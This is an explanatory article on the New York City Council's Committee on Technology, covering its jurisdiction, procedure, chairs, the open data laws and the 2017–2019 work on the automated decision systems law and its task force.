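# The New York City Council Committee on Technology: Jurisdiction, Chairs and Work on Algorithms

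## What the committee oversees, what it can do and who has chaired it

The Committee on Technology is a standing committee of the New York City Council, the city's 51-member legislature. Standing committees are permanent, and the Council sets their titles and subjects in its Rules. This one oversees the agency that runs much of the city government's computing and telecommunications, and it considers many of the Council's technology bills. It began in 2002 as a select committee on technology in government, and eight council members have chaired it. The city's use of algorithms has been a recurring subject since 2017, when the committee took up the bill that became Local Law 49 of 2018. That law created a task force on automated decisions. In October 2026 the whole Council held a hearing on the risks of artificial intelligence.

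On January 15, 2026, the New York City Council filled its 36 standing committees. Technology got only five members, compared with 17 for Finance and 13 for Education, according to the Council's *Minutes of the Proceedings for the Stated Meeting* (2026). Carmen De La Rosa became Technology's chair, and the other members were Amanda Farías, Jennifer Gutiérrez, Shahana Hanif and Julie Won.

### How a bill gets through

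Most of the procedure described below comes from the New York City Council's *Rules of the Council* (2023). In October 2025 the Council adopted its largest package of rule changes in more than a decade, which renumbered many rules. Weinberg (2025), policy director of the nonpartisan open-government group Citizens Union, judged in *Testimony before the City Council Committee on Rules, Privileges and Elections* that most of the draft package tidied the rules without changing their substance. The Council elected in November 2025 kept the revised rules at its first meeting, on January 7, 2026, after a motion transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Sandra Ung moves to continue the 2024-2025 rules* (2026). This section gives later changes where they affect a step.

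A bill before the Council is called an "introduction", or Int., and is numbered in order within the Council's session. The Speaker, whom the members elect to lead the Council, refers each bill to a committee as soon as a member introduces it. Until that committee first meets on the bill, the Speaker can move it to another committee, and the lead sponsor can ask the Speaker to do so. The Speaker can also refer a bill to two committees, which vote separately. The bill goes forward only if both approve it.

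The chair calls the committee's meetings and decides which bills get a public hearing. Under the 2023 Rules, the Speaker could stop a meeting only by stating in writing that the topic lay outside the committee's jurisdiction, that the time clashed with something else, or that staff were short and the committee had already met or planned to meet that month. A majority of the committee could petition for a meeting the chair had not called, as could a bill's lead sponsor 60 days after introducing the bill. Once a bill had 34 sponsors, two thirds of the Council, the committee had to meet within 60 days and vote on whether to schedule a hearing, unless the lead sponsor asked for a delay.

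Approving a bill takes a majority of all the committee's members, not just those present. A five-member committee needs three votes, so if only three members attend, all three must agree. Before it can vote, the committee also needs a fiscal impact statement, which is an estimate of the bill's cost from the Council's Finance Division. An approved bill goes to the full Council, which votes on it at a stated meeting, one of the Council's regular sessions. A rejected bill stays on the committee's calendar, and members can return to it later.

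A bill needs 26 of the 51 votes to pass the full Council. The mayor then has 30 days to sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature, and the Council can override a veto with 34 votes. An introduction becomes a local law only after this process, and it then gets a new number that shows the year.

The full Council can also pull a bill out of a committee by majority vote, through a motion to discharge. In 2023 seven members had to back such a motion before the Council would consider it. The September 2025 draft raised the number to eleven, Citizens Union objected, and the Council settled on nine, according to Citizens Union's *Statement on Approved Revisions to the Rules of the City Council* (2025). Members rarely use the procedure, Weinberg noted, so in practice a technology bill needs the goodwill of the chair and the Speaker.

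A committee can act much faster on a "preconsidered" item, one that no member has yet formally introduced, by taking it up and sending it to the full Council the same day. The rules committee and the full Council both approved the Council's 2026 committee assignments this way on January 15. Weinberg complained that this leaves the public little time to read a measure, and that the 2025 draft wrote the practice into the Rules for the first time without limiting it.

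When a session ends, the Council files every bill that has not passed, which takes it off the calendar. A member who wants to revive a bill must reintroduce it in the new session under a new number, and the committee starts over. Sessions match the members' terms, which vary in length. The New York City Council's *Meeting Calendar* lists sessions for 2018–2021, 2022–2023, 2024–2025 and 2026–2029. The two short sessions resulted from redistricting after the 2020 census. A bill introduced in early 2024 therefore had two years to pass, while one introduced in early 2026 has almost four. Under the 2023 Rules, bills that a member sponsored alone also lapsed if that member left the Council mid-session.

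### The jurisdiction

The Rules define each committee's subject in a short entry, usually a list of agencies. Technology's entry starts more broadly than most, with "Technology in New York City". It then lists the Department of Information Technology and Telecommunications (DoITT), but only for "non- land use-related issues"; the Mayor's Office of Media & Entertainment, whose work includes film permits; and NYC TV, the city's television service. The last item is "dissemination of public information through the use of technology", which is broad enough to cover city websites and the publication of government data.

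The exception for land use stems from how the city formed DoITT. A 1994 local law merged the Computer and Data Communications Services Agency, which ran computer systems for other city agencies, with the Department of Telecommunications and Energy, which dealt with the cable television companies. The new department therefore provided the city government's computer services and also managed telecommunications franchises, the agreements that let private companies run cables and equipment through and above the public streets.

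Franchises concern the use of city property, and the Council handles them alongside zoning. Under the City Charter, an agency can award a franchise only after the Council has passed a resolution authorizing franchises of that type. The Committee on Land Use, which has a nine-member Subcommittee on Zoning and Franchises, handles these resolutions. DoITT is therefore listed under both committees, without qualification under Land Use and with an exception for franchises under Technology. If the city wants to let companies put new antennas on street poles, the authorizing resolution goes to Land Use. If the department's data center fails, or it runs late on a software project for another agency, the Committee on Technology is responsible for oversight. Some subjects involve both committees. A public Wi-Fi kiosk stands on the sidewalk under a franchise, but it may also collect data about its users,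 and the Rules do not specify where one committee's jurisdiction ends.

The committee's jurisdiction over "Technology in New York City" also has limits, which matter more for algorithms than the split over franchises does. Nearly every city agency uses software, but nearly all of them belong to other committees. The New York City Council's January 2026 list puts the Police Department under Public Safety, so oversight of police cameras or facial recognition falls first to that committee. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces rules on private businesses, belongs to the committee of the same name. The Committee on Contracts oversees the city's procurement policies, including those under which agencies buy software. Even the Financial Information Services Agency, a technology agency that runs the city's financial computer systems, belongs to Governmental Operations.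 Technology can still examine how these agencies use computers, since its entry in the list covers the subject as well as the department. But when a bill touches another committee's agency, the Speaker decides where to send it, and may send it to both committees or leave Technology out.

In January 2022 Mayor Eric Adams signed Executive Order 3, which merged DoITT with other city technology offices, including the cybersecurity command and the data analytics and privacy offices. The merged agency is called the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) and is led by a chief technology officer who reports to the mayor.

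The Council's Rules still name DoITT instead of OTI in the entry for the Technology Committee. Members adopted that entry on January 15, 2026, as part of the amended Rule 7.20, and its wording is identical to that in the 2023 Rules. The Council could have updated the name then, because the same resolution dealt with the whole list of committees. The 2023 entry for consumer protection also used an old name, the Department of Consumer Affairs, but the 2026 entry uses the current one.

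The entry may still name DoITT because the department still exists in law. Chapter 48 of the City Charter establishes it under that name, and a mayor can reorganize offices by executive order but cannot amend the Charter that way. Local laws that give duties to "the department of information technology and telecommunications" also remain in force, and OTI carries out those duties. The old wording therefore probably does little to limit the committee's jurisdiction. The entry does not name the offices that joined DoITT in 2022, but "Technology in New York City" is broad enough to cover them.

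The full list of committees may have changed since the January text. The rules committee approved further changes to the standing committees on January 29 and, on May 14, approved Resolution 473, which amends Rule 7.20 for "certain Standing Committees", according to tldrgov's *Committee on Rules, Privileges, Elections, Standards and Ethics* (2026). Technology does not seem to have been one of them. The New York City Council's official *Committee on Technology* page still had the old entry after the May vote, including its reference to DoITT.

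### Powers and their limits

Much of the committee's work is oversight rather than legislation. It holds hearings where members question agency officials in public about a program, a contract or a failure. The 2023 Rules made this a regular duty by requiring committees to review the policies and management of their agencies and to hold hearings on the Mayor's Management Report, the mayor's published account of how each agency is performing. Members of other committees could attend and ask questions but not vote.

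Committees also review their agencies' budget requests and make nonbinding recommendations to the Finance Committee. The Committee on Technology questions OTI about its spending, then passes its views to the Finance Committee, which is much larger and has to consider every other agency as well.

Before testifying to the committee, city officials had to affirm that their testimony would be true to the best of their knowledge. The committee could also issue a subpoena, a formal demand for a witness or documents. The chair signed it after a majority of the committee voted for it, or the Speaker could sign one without such a vote. On a committee of five, three members could therefore demand an agency's records. If the agency refused, the Council would have to go to court to enforce the demand.

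How much of this survives in the rules now in force? The resolution of January 15, 2026 reprints several of the rules on committees, which settles some points:

- The full Council elects the chairs, and removing one in mid-session without the chair's consent takes two thirds of all members.
- Technology must meet at least once every two months, apart from July and August.
- Members of other committees may question witnesses, and may now also submit written information for the record.

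That resolution did not change the rules on subpoenas, testimony and budget advice. For the first two, the Charter is a more reliable source than the 2023 text because the Council cannot amend the Charter by resolution. Section 29 of the Charter gives every standing committee the power to require witnesses to attend, take their testimony under oath and demand documents. It also requires each committee to hold at least one hearing a year on every agency it oversees. The advisory role on budgets rests more on the Rules. Weinberg reviewed the substantive changes in the 2025 draft, mentioned no loss of committee powers and described several of the additions as strengthening oversight, so the budget role very likely continues as before.

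None of these powers lets the committee run an agency. It cannot hire or dismiss the chief technology officer, cancel a contract, switch off an algorithm or order OTI to publish a list of the algorithms in use. Those decisions belong to the mayor and the mayor's appointees. An official who testifies that an agency disagrees with the committee has broken no rule. To compel an agency to act, members need the full Council to pass a local law, and either the mayor must accept it or the Council must have enough votes to override a veto. On its own, the committee can make officials answer in public and on the record, which is more useful when an agency would prefer to keep quiet than when it is willing to disagree openly.

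Under the 2023 Rules, the Speaker could also bring a subject before all council members by convening the Committee of the Whole, in which they sit as one committee with the Speaker in the chair. The Speaker could do this at any time and without any standing committee's consent, but had to give members and the public notice, with a list of the items for discussion, as early as practicable.

### The eight chairs

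The chair calls the meetings and chooses the hearing topics, so the committee's work has followed the interests of whoever held the post. Five of the seven changes of chair came when a new session began.

| Chair | Took the post | Left the post |
|---|---|---|
| Gale Brewer | 2002 | End of 2009 |
| Daniel Garodnick | 2010 | Between late 2010 and February 2012 |
| Fernando Cabrera | Between late 2010 and February 2012 | End of 2013 |
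| James Vacca | 2014 | End of 2017 |
| Peter Koo | 2018 | Between April and November 2019 |
| Robert Holden | Between April 2019 and January 2020 | End of 2021 |
| Jennifer Gutiérrez | 2022 | End of 2025 |
| Carmen De La Rosa | January 15, 2026 | In office as of December 2026 |

Two of the handovers happened mid-session, and their exact dates are uncertain. Garodnick was still chair in late 2010, and Cabrera was chair by February 2012. Koo was chair in April 2019 but a "former chair" by that November, and Holden was chair by January 2020. Holden may have taken over directly from Koo, or the post may have been vacant for some weeks.

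Brewer served longest, through three sessions, two of them short. Gutiérrez's four years spanned two sessions, so any bill still pending at the end of 2023 had to start again under the same chair. In 2026 the Council approved De La Rosa as the new chair, along with the chairs of all the other committees, by 51 votes to none. Gutiérrez stayed on the committee as an ordinary member, and Brewer became chair of Governmental Operations in the same vote.

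## From a select committee to open data, 2002–2016

Gale Brewer had just been elected from the Upper West Side of Manhattan when she became the first chair of the Select Committee on Technology in Government. A select committee handles one subject and is not one of the Council's permanent committees. About 15 experts testified at the committee's first hearing early in 2002, according to Gotham Gazette's *The City Council Gets Serious About Tech*. Marcia Van Wagner of the Citizens Budget Commission, a group that studies the city's finances, estimated that awarding city contracts online could save about $135 million a year. David McCraw, a lawyer for the *Daily News*, complained that the press and the public could not easily get the public documents that the city stored electronically.

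Several witnesses called for a "Tech Czar", a senior official who would set technology policy for the whole city. DoITT handled the technical work, but no official planned for issues such as access to public records, or for the half of New Yorkers who had no Internet connection at home. The 1989 City Charter had created a Commission on Public Information and Communication to widen access to city information, but the commission had rarely met since losing its funding in 1991.

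### A permanent committee with a shorter name

Brewer was still announcing events for the "Select Committee" in the autumn of 2003 (Government Technology, *Tech on NYC Agenda*, 2003). The committee had dropped "Select" from its name by December 17, 2004, when its policy analyst called it the "Committee on Technology in Government" in a notice, *Upcoming hearings by the New York City Council's Committee on Technology* (Lai, 2004). The change may have come in January 2004, when a new Council session began.

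*Principles of Council Reform*, a Citizens Union report (Israel, Nagahawatte and Dadey, 2006), gives firmer evidence that the committee had become permanent. Its 2005 lists include Technology in Government among the standing committees and show the select committees separately. Brewer received a $10,000 stipend as chair, while the chairs of the select committees on civil rights, community development and Lower Manhattan redevelopment received $4,000 each. The number of standing committees rose from 31 to 43 under Gifford Miller, the Speaker from 2002 to 2005, so Technology's promotion was part of a general expansion. Citizens Union suggested that the Council reduce the number.

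The words "in Government" disappeared from the committee's name between the summer of 2009 and the spring of 2010. The change most likely came on January 21, 2010, when the Council had before it a resolution on "new Standing Committees" (The City Record, 2010). In April 2011, DoITT's commissioner still used the old name in the heading of her testimony, *Oversight Hearing on Establishing Citywide IT Strategy* (Post, 2011), but used the new one in her greeting.

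The shorter name made little visible difference to the committee's work. Brewer had already held hearings on subjects well outside government, such as Internet service for private businesses, before the change, and the next two chairs still spent much of their time on the city's own computers.

### Brewer's early subjects

On April 29, 2003, the committee examined whether the city should buy more open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. Oregon's legislature was debating a bill to make the state consider open-source products in every software purchase, and Brewer wanted to know whether New York could do something similar. *Big Apple Considers Taking Bite from Open Source* (Proffitt, 2003) reported that participants found the debate "polarizing". The local software industry's trade association helped find the witnesses but stayed neutral because its members disagreed. Council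 staff said they still had a lot of facts to gather before anyone drafted a bill.

Two hearings in January 2005 show the committee's range. The committee held the first at a Brooklyn engineering school to examine whether local businesses were suffering from a "broadband gap", and it invited Philadelphia's chief information officer to describe that city's wireless plans. The second dealt with NYCMap, the city's official digital base map. According to *Recap of the Brooklyn broadband hearing and upcoming hearings* (Lai, 2005), DoITT let outsiders use the map only under license, and the committee asked whether the terms were too strict and how the city could release more without endangering public safety.

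The broadband work led to a law that set up a task force on the subject. Brewer won passage of the bill in December 2005. The mayor and the Council jointly chose the members, and the task force was to hold hearings in all five boroughs. By spring 2007 it had held one, in the Bronx. Brewer said that many families could not afford what the cable and telephone companies charged.

An earlier Brewer law required the city to publish data from 311, its telephone line for complaints and non-emergency requests, but did not require a usable format. The city released the figures as PDF files. Community boards, the neighborhood bodies that advise the city on local services, wanted to sort the complaints and combine them with their own records, but found the PDFs too hard to work with. Brewer described the problem in a 2007 online interview, Gotham Gazette's *Data to the People*.

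### The Open Data Law

Brewer's next bill, Int. 991-2009, would have made every agency put its public data online in a form that computers could process. It would have given DoITT until January 2010 to set technical standards and agencies until 2013 to publish everything. Web developers, the State Senate's chief information officer and officials from other cities supported the bill at Brewer's 2009 hearing, according to NY Press' *Brewer Wants City Data Online*. Mayor Michael Bloomberg's officials objected that the public could already find most city information, that a broad mandate would cost too much and that people would struggle to use a portal full of raw data.

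Brewer thought it virtually impossible to tell which data would be most valuable before publishing them, a witness recalled in Visual Studio Magazine (2010). This was an argument against limiting costs by publishing only the most valuable data. It was also an argument for a rule that covered all public data, with exceptions written into the law, rather than one that let each agency choose.

The 2009 bill lapsed with the session. Brewer, who had by then moved to the Committee on Governmental Operations, reintroduced it as Int. 29 in 2010. Daniel Garodnick, her successor at Technology, held a hearing on it on June 21, 2010, with Brewer beside him. Urban Omnibus' *Open Data Standards for City Agencies* (2010) reported that DoITT testified in support this time. The city had meanwhile opened the NYC DataMine, a site with nearly 200 data sets, so the bill would now extend something the administration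 was already doing.

The Council passed the bill on February 29, 2012, when Fernando Cabrera was Technology chair, and Bloomberg signed it on March 7 as Local Law 11 of 2012. In New York City Council's *City Council To Pass GroundBreaking Open Data Bill* (2012), Speaker Christine Quinn used traffic accidents as an example of what the bill would change. The Council could already get accident figures, but not in a form that could be sorted by neighborhood or cause.

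The law's text, which appears in the Sunlight Foundation's *Open Data Policy Collection*, set these deadlines:

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | DoITT publishes a manual of technical standards |
| March 2013 | Data sets that agencies already have online go onto a single city portal |
| September 2013 | DoITT submits a plan that lists each agency's public data sets and when they will appear |
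| July 15, 2014, and every year after | DoITT updates the plan |
| December 31, 2018 | All public data sets are on the portal, or the plan explains why not |

Agencies had to keep the data up to date and could not make people register or buy a license to use it. Setting the final deadline five years later than in Brewer's first draft spread the cost over more years.

The law's definition of a "public data set" excluded anything an agency could withhold under freedom of information rules, records of internal deliberations, and "proprietary applications, computer code, software, operating systems or similar materials". Agencies made the initial decision about what fell under these exceptions, and the law gave the public no right to sue if they decided wrongly. John Kaehny, who runs the open-government group Reinvent Albany and helped craft the law, later said that critics could only "name and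 shame" an agency that fell behind. This made the committee's oversight hearings more important, since they were one of the few places where an agency had to explain a missing data set.

### Data centers, 911 and consultants

While the open data bill was pending, the committee also oversaw DoITT's attempt to centralize the city's computing. In May 2010, DoITT commissioner Carole Post told three committees, including Garodnick's, that city agencies had more than 50 separate data centers and that DoITT would merge them. She asked for an operating budget of about $359 million for the 2011 fiscal year (Post, 2010, *Fiscal Year 2011 Executive Budget*).

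By March 2011, when Cabrera chaired the committee, DoITT had opened a new data center in Brooklyn. Post said that more than 40 agencies would move their systems there over five years and that the city would save roughly $100 million. In *Fiscal Year 2011 Preliminary Budget*, Post (2011) expected savings of just over $5 million in the first year, which was DoITT's target. Most of the $100 million depended on moves that had not yet happened.

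The city was bringing its police, fire and ambulance 911 dispatchers together in one Brooklyn center and building a second center in the Bronx, at a cost that had reached about $2 billion by 2012. After the city responded poorly to a snowstorm in December 2010, it ordered an outside review, which produced up to 80 recommendations. On May 29, 2012, Cabrera asked DoITT's head, Rahul Merchant, which recommendations the agency would adopt. Merchant had been in the job about four weeks and said he needed more time to answer.

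Council members had trouble establishing basic facts at the same hearing. Cabrera cited a newspaper report that Hewlett-Packard had charged $355,000 to install a few electrical cables at the 911 center. DoITT's lawyer replied that the final contract was for $260,000 and covered 1,500 cables. Domenic Recchia, chair of the Finance Committee, asked for the unedited version of the outside review, and Merchant said his deputies had told him there was none. Bussanich (2012) reported for LaborPress that Merchant disclosed that DoITT had about 603 consultants, who cost $50 million a year. Recchia demanded a list of the contractors by the end of the week. DoITT's proposed budget had by then grown 23 percent in two years, to about $442 million.

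### Vacca and the problem of compliance

James Vacca, a Bronx Democrat who became chair in 2014, made open data his main subject. In September 2015 he and five colleagues announced seven bills to fix the 2012 law, and the committee discussed them on October 1. DoITT's Albert Webber testified that the portal held nearly 1,400 data sets and maps from more than 80 agencies and other city entities. He said only about 120 of them refreshed automatically and staff had to update the rest by hand (Webber, 2015, *Oversight on Open Data and Proposed Legislative Package*).

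A count of data sets could not show how much was missing. The civic technology group BetaNYC (2015) pointed out that the public had asked for close to 180 data sets through the city's request system, of which the city had approved six and rejected seven. The group did not support every bill. It doubted that the Council should set data formats by law, and cared more about the quality of the data than the quantity.

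Mayor Bill de Blasio, who as a council member had sat on Brewer's committee in 2005, signed five of the bills on November 30, 2015. Reinvent Albany's *What the NYC Open Data Law Requires* (2016) sets out the results:

- DoITT must keep old versions of data sets (Local Law 106).
- Every data set needs a "data dictionary" that explains its contents (Local Law 107).
- Agencies must attach map coordinates to addresses (Local Law 108).
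- DoITT must answer a request for data within two weeks, and the agency that owns the data within two months (Local Law 109).
- When an agency updates data on its own website, the portal must match within ten days (Local Law 110).

The last was Vacca's own bill, which had originally allowed three days. Two more laws followed in January 2016. Local Law 7 required agencies to review the data they released under freedom of information requests and report how much of it had reached the portal. Local Law 8 required outside checks on compliance, but in a weaker form than its sponsors had proposed. Under the first draft, the Commissioner of Investigation, the city's anti-corruption official, would have done the audits. Webber objected that the commissioner would have to inspect confidential data. The final law let the mayor pick the examiner, and de Blasio picked the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics,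 which already helped run the open data program.

The committee held another compliance hearing in September 2016 and one on the first examinations in early 2017. The data office reported that the three agencies it had examined, Correction, Sanitation, and Housing Preservation and Development, were "in good standing". Reinvent Albany's witness asked how Sanitation could be in good standing when some data sets on its public list were not on the portal. The office replied that it had not yet decided whether those sets were public. Vacca asked when the office would examine the police and learned that it had not scheduled them, according to Gotham Gazette's *Open Data Compliance the Focus at Oversight Hearing*.

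Vacca also took up data privacy. In February 2016 the committee considered bills on securing personal information and wiping discarded city computers. In *Testimony before the New York City Council Committee on Technology*, DoITT's commissioner, Roest (2016), said that city policy had required such wiping since 2011. At a broader privacy hearing in April 2017, Roest disclosed that hackers had stolen city data twice since 2014, and Vacca questioned her about LinkNYC, the sidewalk Wi-Fi kiosks. Afterwards he said that the city needed an agency responsible for privacy, according to Gotham Gazette's *City Council Examines Data Privacy, Security*.

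### From open data to algorithms

Later in 2017 Vacca introduced a bill to open up the algorithms that city agencies use. The bill may look like the next step in open data, and his own words partly support that reading. Gotham Gazette's *City Council Hears Testimony on 'Open Data 2.0' Bills* covered his last open data hearing that autumn, where he said, "Access to government information ensures public institutions can be held accountable." The same reasoning applies to programs that help agencies make decisions. The algorithm bill was Int. 1696 and the main open data bill at that hearing was Int. 1707, so Vacca was working on both at about the same time.

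In 2015 the open data groups instead wanted clearer labels, common formats and faster replies. In 2017 Kaehny and BetaNYC's director, Noel Hidalgo, worried that the new bill would move the final deadline from 2018 to 2021, and Brewer, by then Manhattan's borough president, wanted the public to be able to sue. Vacca's remarks on privacy come closer to the later argument about algorithms because they concern how institutions use data and whom they harm. In April 2017 he cited studies showing that data collection and privacy violations hurt poorer people most.

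The 2012 law was also poorly suited to revealing how agencies' algorithms worked. It treated an agency's final decisions about people, such as who qualified for a benefit or had to pay a penalty, as data that the agency might have to publish, but it excluded computer code. The seven amendments of 2015 and 2016 kept that exclusion. Open data therefore probably gave Vacca the principle of public access and a committee used to pressing agencies for information, while the demand to examine the programs themselves came from elsewhere and required a separate law.

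## The first algorithm law and its disputed task force, 2017–2021

James Vacca introduced Int. 1696 on August 24, 2017, four months before term limits ended his time on the Council. Julia Powles, a researcher at Cornell Tech, reported in ArtsJournal's *New York City’s Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* that the bill grew partly out of Vacca's feeling that his local precinct in the Bronx had never properly explained the formula behind its staffing. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica had reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. That investigation also inspired the bill, according to Schwarz (2020), in *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, which the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) submitted to the committee. By 2017, city agencies were using algorithms to match students with schools, assess teachers and look for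 Medicaid fraud.

### How the bill lost its disclosure rules

Vacca's first draft was only about a hundred words long. It covered any agency that used an algorithm to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. The agency would have had to publish the program's source code and let members of the public submit data to see what results the program gave. For instance, someone the program had flagged for a penalty could have changed one detail and checked whether the result changed.

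The committee heard the bill on October 16, 2017, in an overflowing room. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) lists 19 people who testified in person or in writing, including officials from DoITT and the city's data analytics office, public defenders, academics and a Google employee. Most of the public comments supported the bill. Rashida Richardson, then at the NYCLU, was one of the supporters and later edited the critics' history of the law.

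Supporters could point to a September report by ProPublica and the *New York Times* that the city medical examiner's office had used a faulty algorithm to analyze complex DNA samples in thousands of criminal cases. An outside expert had found the problems by reading the source code, which suggested that a general description of a program might not reveal its errors.

City officials doubted that agencies could carry out the bill as Vacca had written it. They also warned that published code would expose the city's systems to attack, and that people who knew how a program allocated services could "game" it. Technology companies objected that they would have to give away trade secrets. Freddi Goldstein, a spokeswoman for Mayor Bill de Blasio, told Powles that publishing a contractor's proprietary information would break the city's agreements and drive other companies away.

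Powles and two colleagues, Helen Nissenbaum and Thomas Ristenpart, had warned the committee that companies could use the trade-secret argument to block almost any disclosure. As a compromise, they proposed publishing less than the full code and examining the data behind each system more closely. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told Government Technology that independent auditors could check the programs for bias without the city publishing any code. She also thought New York was a big enough customer to insist on openness when it signed contracts.

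A second draft that autumn took up some of these ideas. It would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system that agencies used, with each system's purpose and the decisions it affected. The city would then have had to say how it would release technical information about each system, or explain why it could not. The draft would also have created a task force and required agencies to give it information. The administration rejected this draft too. Trade secrets are a poor explanation for the rejection, since the draft let the city withhold technical details for legal reasons and a list of systems need not contain any code.

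On December 7 the committee approved a third version, Int. 1696-A, which kept the task force and dropped the disclosure rules. Vacca told Powles that many of the people involved wanted to go "a little slower". The full Council passed the bill 47–0 on December 11.

The bill became Local Law 49 of 2018 without de Blasio's signature. It took effect as law on January 11, 2018, because his 30 days to act had run out. The city clerk's certificate in the New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018) records that he returned the bill unsigned on January 17. Fordham IPLJ's *New York City’s Push for Accountable Algorithms* incorrectly reported that he signed it on January 11.

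| | First text, August 2017 | Final text, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Those that target services, impose penalties or direct policing | Any that make or help make agency decisions affecting the public |
| Source code | Agencies publish it | No duty to publish; the task force recommends how to release technical information "where appropriate" |
| Public testing | People submit data and see the results | No such duty |
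| Who must act | Every agency that uses such a program | The mayor, who appoints the task force |

The final law thus covered more programs but required much less. It defined an automated decision system (ADS) as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that people use "to make or assist in making decisions". The definition included algorithms from machine learning, other data processing and artificial intelligence, among others. An "agency" ADS was one that an agency used for decisions about rules, policies or actions that affect the public, and the law counted only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints.

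The task force had 18 months to make recommendations on six subjects:

- Criteria for deciding which agency systems its other proposals should cover.
- A procedure for people to request and receive an explanation of a decision that affected them.
- A procedure for finding out whether a system disproportionately affects people of a particular age, race, religion, gender, disability, citizenship status or other protected characteristic.
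- A procedure for responding when such a system harms someone.
- A process for publishing enough information for the public to "meaningfully assess" how each system works and how the city uses it.
- Whether the city could feasibly archive its systems and their data.

The city did not have to follow any of the recommendations. The law gave the task force no power to demand records. It protected proprietary information and any information whose disclosure would interfere with police work or endanger public safety. The mayor or the chair could keep members out of meetings that dealt with such material.

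### Koo's hearing

De Blasio announced the task force in May 2018. It had 17 members and three chairs, all unpaid. The Police Department, the Department of Education and other agencies had seats, as did academics, civil rights lawyers and a technology industry group. The members spent much of that fall and winter trying to define an automated decision system (ADS). The task force's website went up in November 2018 without a full list of members, which the city added in February 2019.

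Peter Koo, Vacca's successor as committee chair, called the task force's leaders to a hearing on April 4, 2019. Jeff Thamkittikasem, the task force's chair and the director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, testified that the city did not plan to give the task force or the public a list of the systems its agencies used. More than halfway through the task force's 18 months, its leaders admitted that the group had not agreed on what counted as an ADS or reviewed any city systems.

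Two members testified against the way the city was running the task force: Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, and Solon Barocas, a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell. They had repeatedly asked for examples. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019), they said the city had suggested only the day before the hearing that two might be coming, and had given no date. The task force had also worked on "ADS Cards", forms on which a system's developers and operators would give specific details about it. The city made the group abandon the cards early in 2019, for reasons the two members said were unclear.

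They asked the Council to do three things:

1. Urge the city to give members enough information and examples to write concrete recommendations, and, if the city refused, amend the law so that members had legal authority to make such requests.
2. Amend the law to allow more time, if identifying the systems and collecting information about them required it.
3. Oversee the task force more actively and consistently, to ensure that the city worked with the members to carry out the law.

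Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that the privacy and security concerns the city had cited were real, but argued that members could weigh them against openness only if they knew the basic facts about actual systems. The law supports their argument to some extent, because the clause that let the chair restrict attendance at sensitive meetings would have had little purpose if no member was ever to see sensitive information.

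The Council did not amend the law. Koo sent Thamkittikasem follow-up questions three weeks later and got a reply in May. The AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University, published its own chart of city algorithms, compiled from press reports and public documents.

The task force held two public forums at a Manhattan law school that spring. In July, Koo and Vacca joined it for a community meeting at the public library in Flushing, Queens. Koo asked the task force to announce the meeting on its website, Richardson reported, but the only notices were at the library and on Koo's Twitter account, and few people came.

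### Two reports

De Blasio released the task force's report on November 19, 2019. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had collected more than 400 suggestions from its members, outside experts and the public, and kept those on which it reached consensus. It mainly proposed a central office to guide agencies. The office would set criteria for identifying the "highest-priority" systems, which agencies would report on first. It would also design a method for checking whether a system harmed a protected group, and run a website where people could ask about decisions. Publication would follow only after legal and security review.

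The task force never replaced the law's definition of an automated decision system. It argued that the definition, taken literally, could cover an employee who adds up a spreadsheet column and acts on the total. Some members preferred a broad definition because a narrow one might leave out important systems, while others thought a broad one would make the recommendations unworkable. The group settled on questions to use in ranking systems, such as whether a program uses personal information, how easily someone can explain it and whether it affects a person's liberty or finances.

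*The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, a Fast Company opinion piece from inside the task force, said city officials had used extreme examples to argue for a definition that covered only algorithms and advanced machine learning. It called those examples a straw man and said some of the most powerful automation still ran on Excel or simple scripts. A spreadsheet used to decide who gets a benefit can do as much damage as a complex model, so a system's effect on people is probably a better test of whether to cover it than its technology. The task force's ranking questions partly reflected this, but they left a future office to decide which systems mattered.

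The members also disagreed about whether the new office should be able to enforce rules, and whether agencies should report their reasons for using each system, its technical features and any evaluations. Neither proposal won consensus. The task force mostly described the difficulties of archiving, which the law had specifically raised.

The critics published their "shadow report", *Confronting Black Boxes*, on December 4. AI Now issued it with contributors from the NYCLU, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and other groups. They had written it before they could read the official report, so it offers a rival account of the process and a set of proposals rather than a point-by-point reply. Meredith Whittaker, an AI Now co-founder who had served on the task force, endorsed it and told WNYC (2019) that the city could have produced the official report without convening a task force.

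The shadow report defined an ADS as any software, system or process meant to replace or assist human decision-making. This definition is at least as broad as the one in Local Law 49, so it would not have solved the spreadsheet problem. The proposals for the police were more specific. The department would keep a public list of its systems with a simple description of each, study how they affected different racial groups, and refuse contracts that prevented audits or hid basic information.

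The two sides also gave different accounts of what the members had seen. Schwarz told the committee in January 2020 that the task force "did not examine any individual ADS" and that the city had blocked outside members from reviewing specific systems. The official report describes a legal review process that eventually let the task force examine four examples, from the Police, Fire, Education and Transportation departments. The city had offered none until the day before Koo's hearing, so these reviews probably came late. The report names the four agencies but not the systems, and none of its recommendations deals with a particular system.

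The city cited residents' privacy, public safety, computer security, contractors' proprietary information and uncertainty about which systems met the definition as reasons for sharing so little. These are reasonable grounds for withholding code or personal records, but weaker grounds for not giving the city's own advisers a list of major systems with their names and purposes. Some of the information was also already public. Schwarz pointed out that the Criminal Justice Agency, which assesses defendants before trial, had put details of its scoring tool online.

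On the day he released the report, de Blasio signed Executive Order 50, which created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer in the Mayor's Office of Operations. City Hall said the officer would continue the task force's work. Richardson told CityLab (2019) that the mayor and the city only wanted "to seem like they did something". Schwarz objected to the order's broad exception for public safety, which he expected the police to use as widely as they could.

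### Holden's hearing and the reporting law

Robert Holden had replaced Koo as chair by then. On November 26, a week after the report came out, Koo introduced Int. 1806, which would require every agency to report each year on the automated decision systems it used. Vacca endorsed the bill in BetaNYC's *Council Member Peter Koo Introduces Bill to Require Reporting* (2019) and hoped the administration intended more than "a bureaucratic shuffling of the deck".

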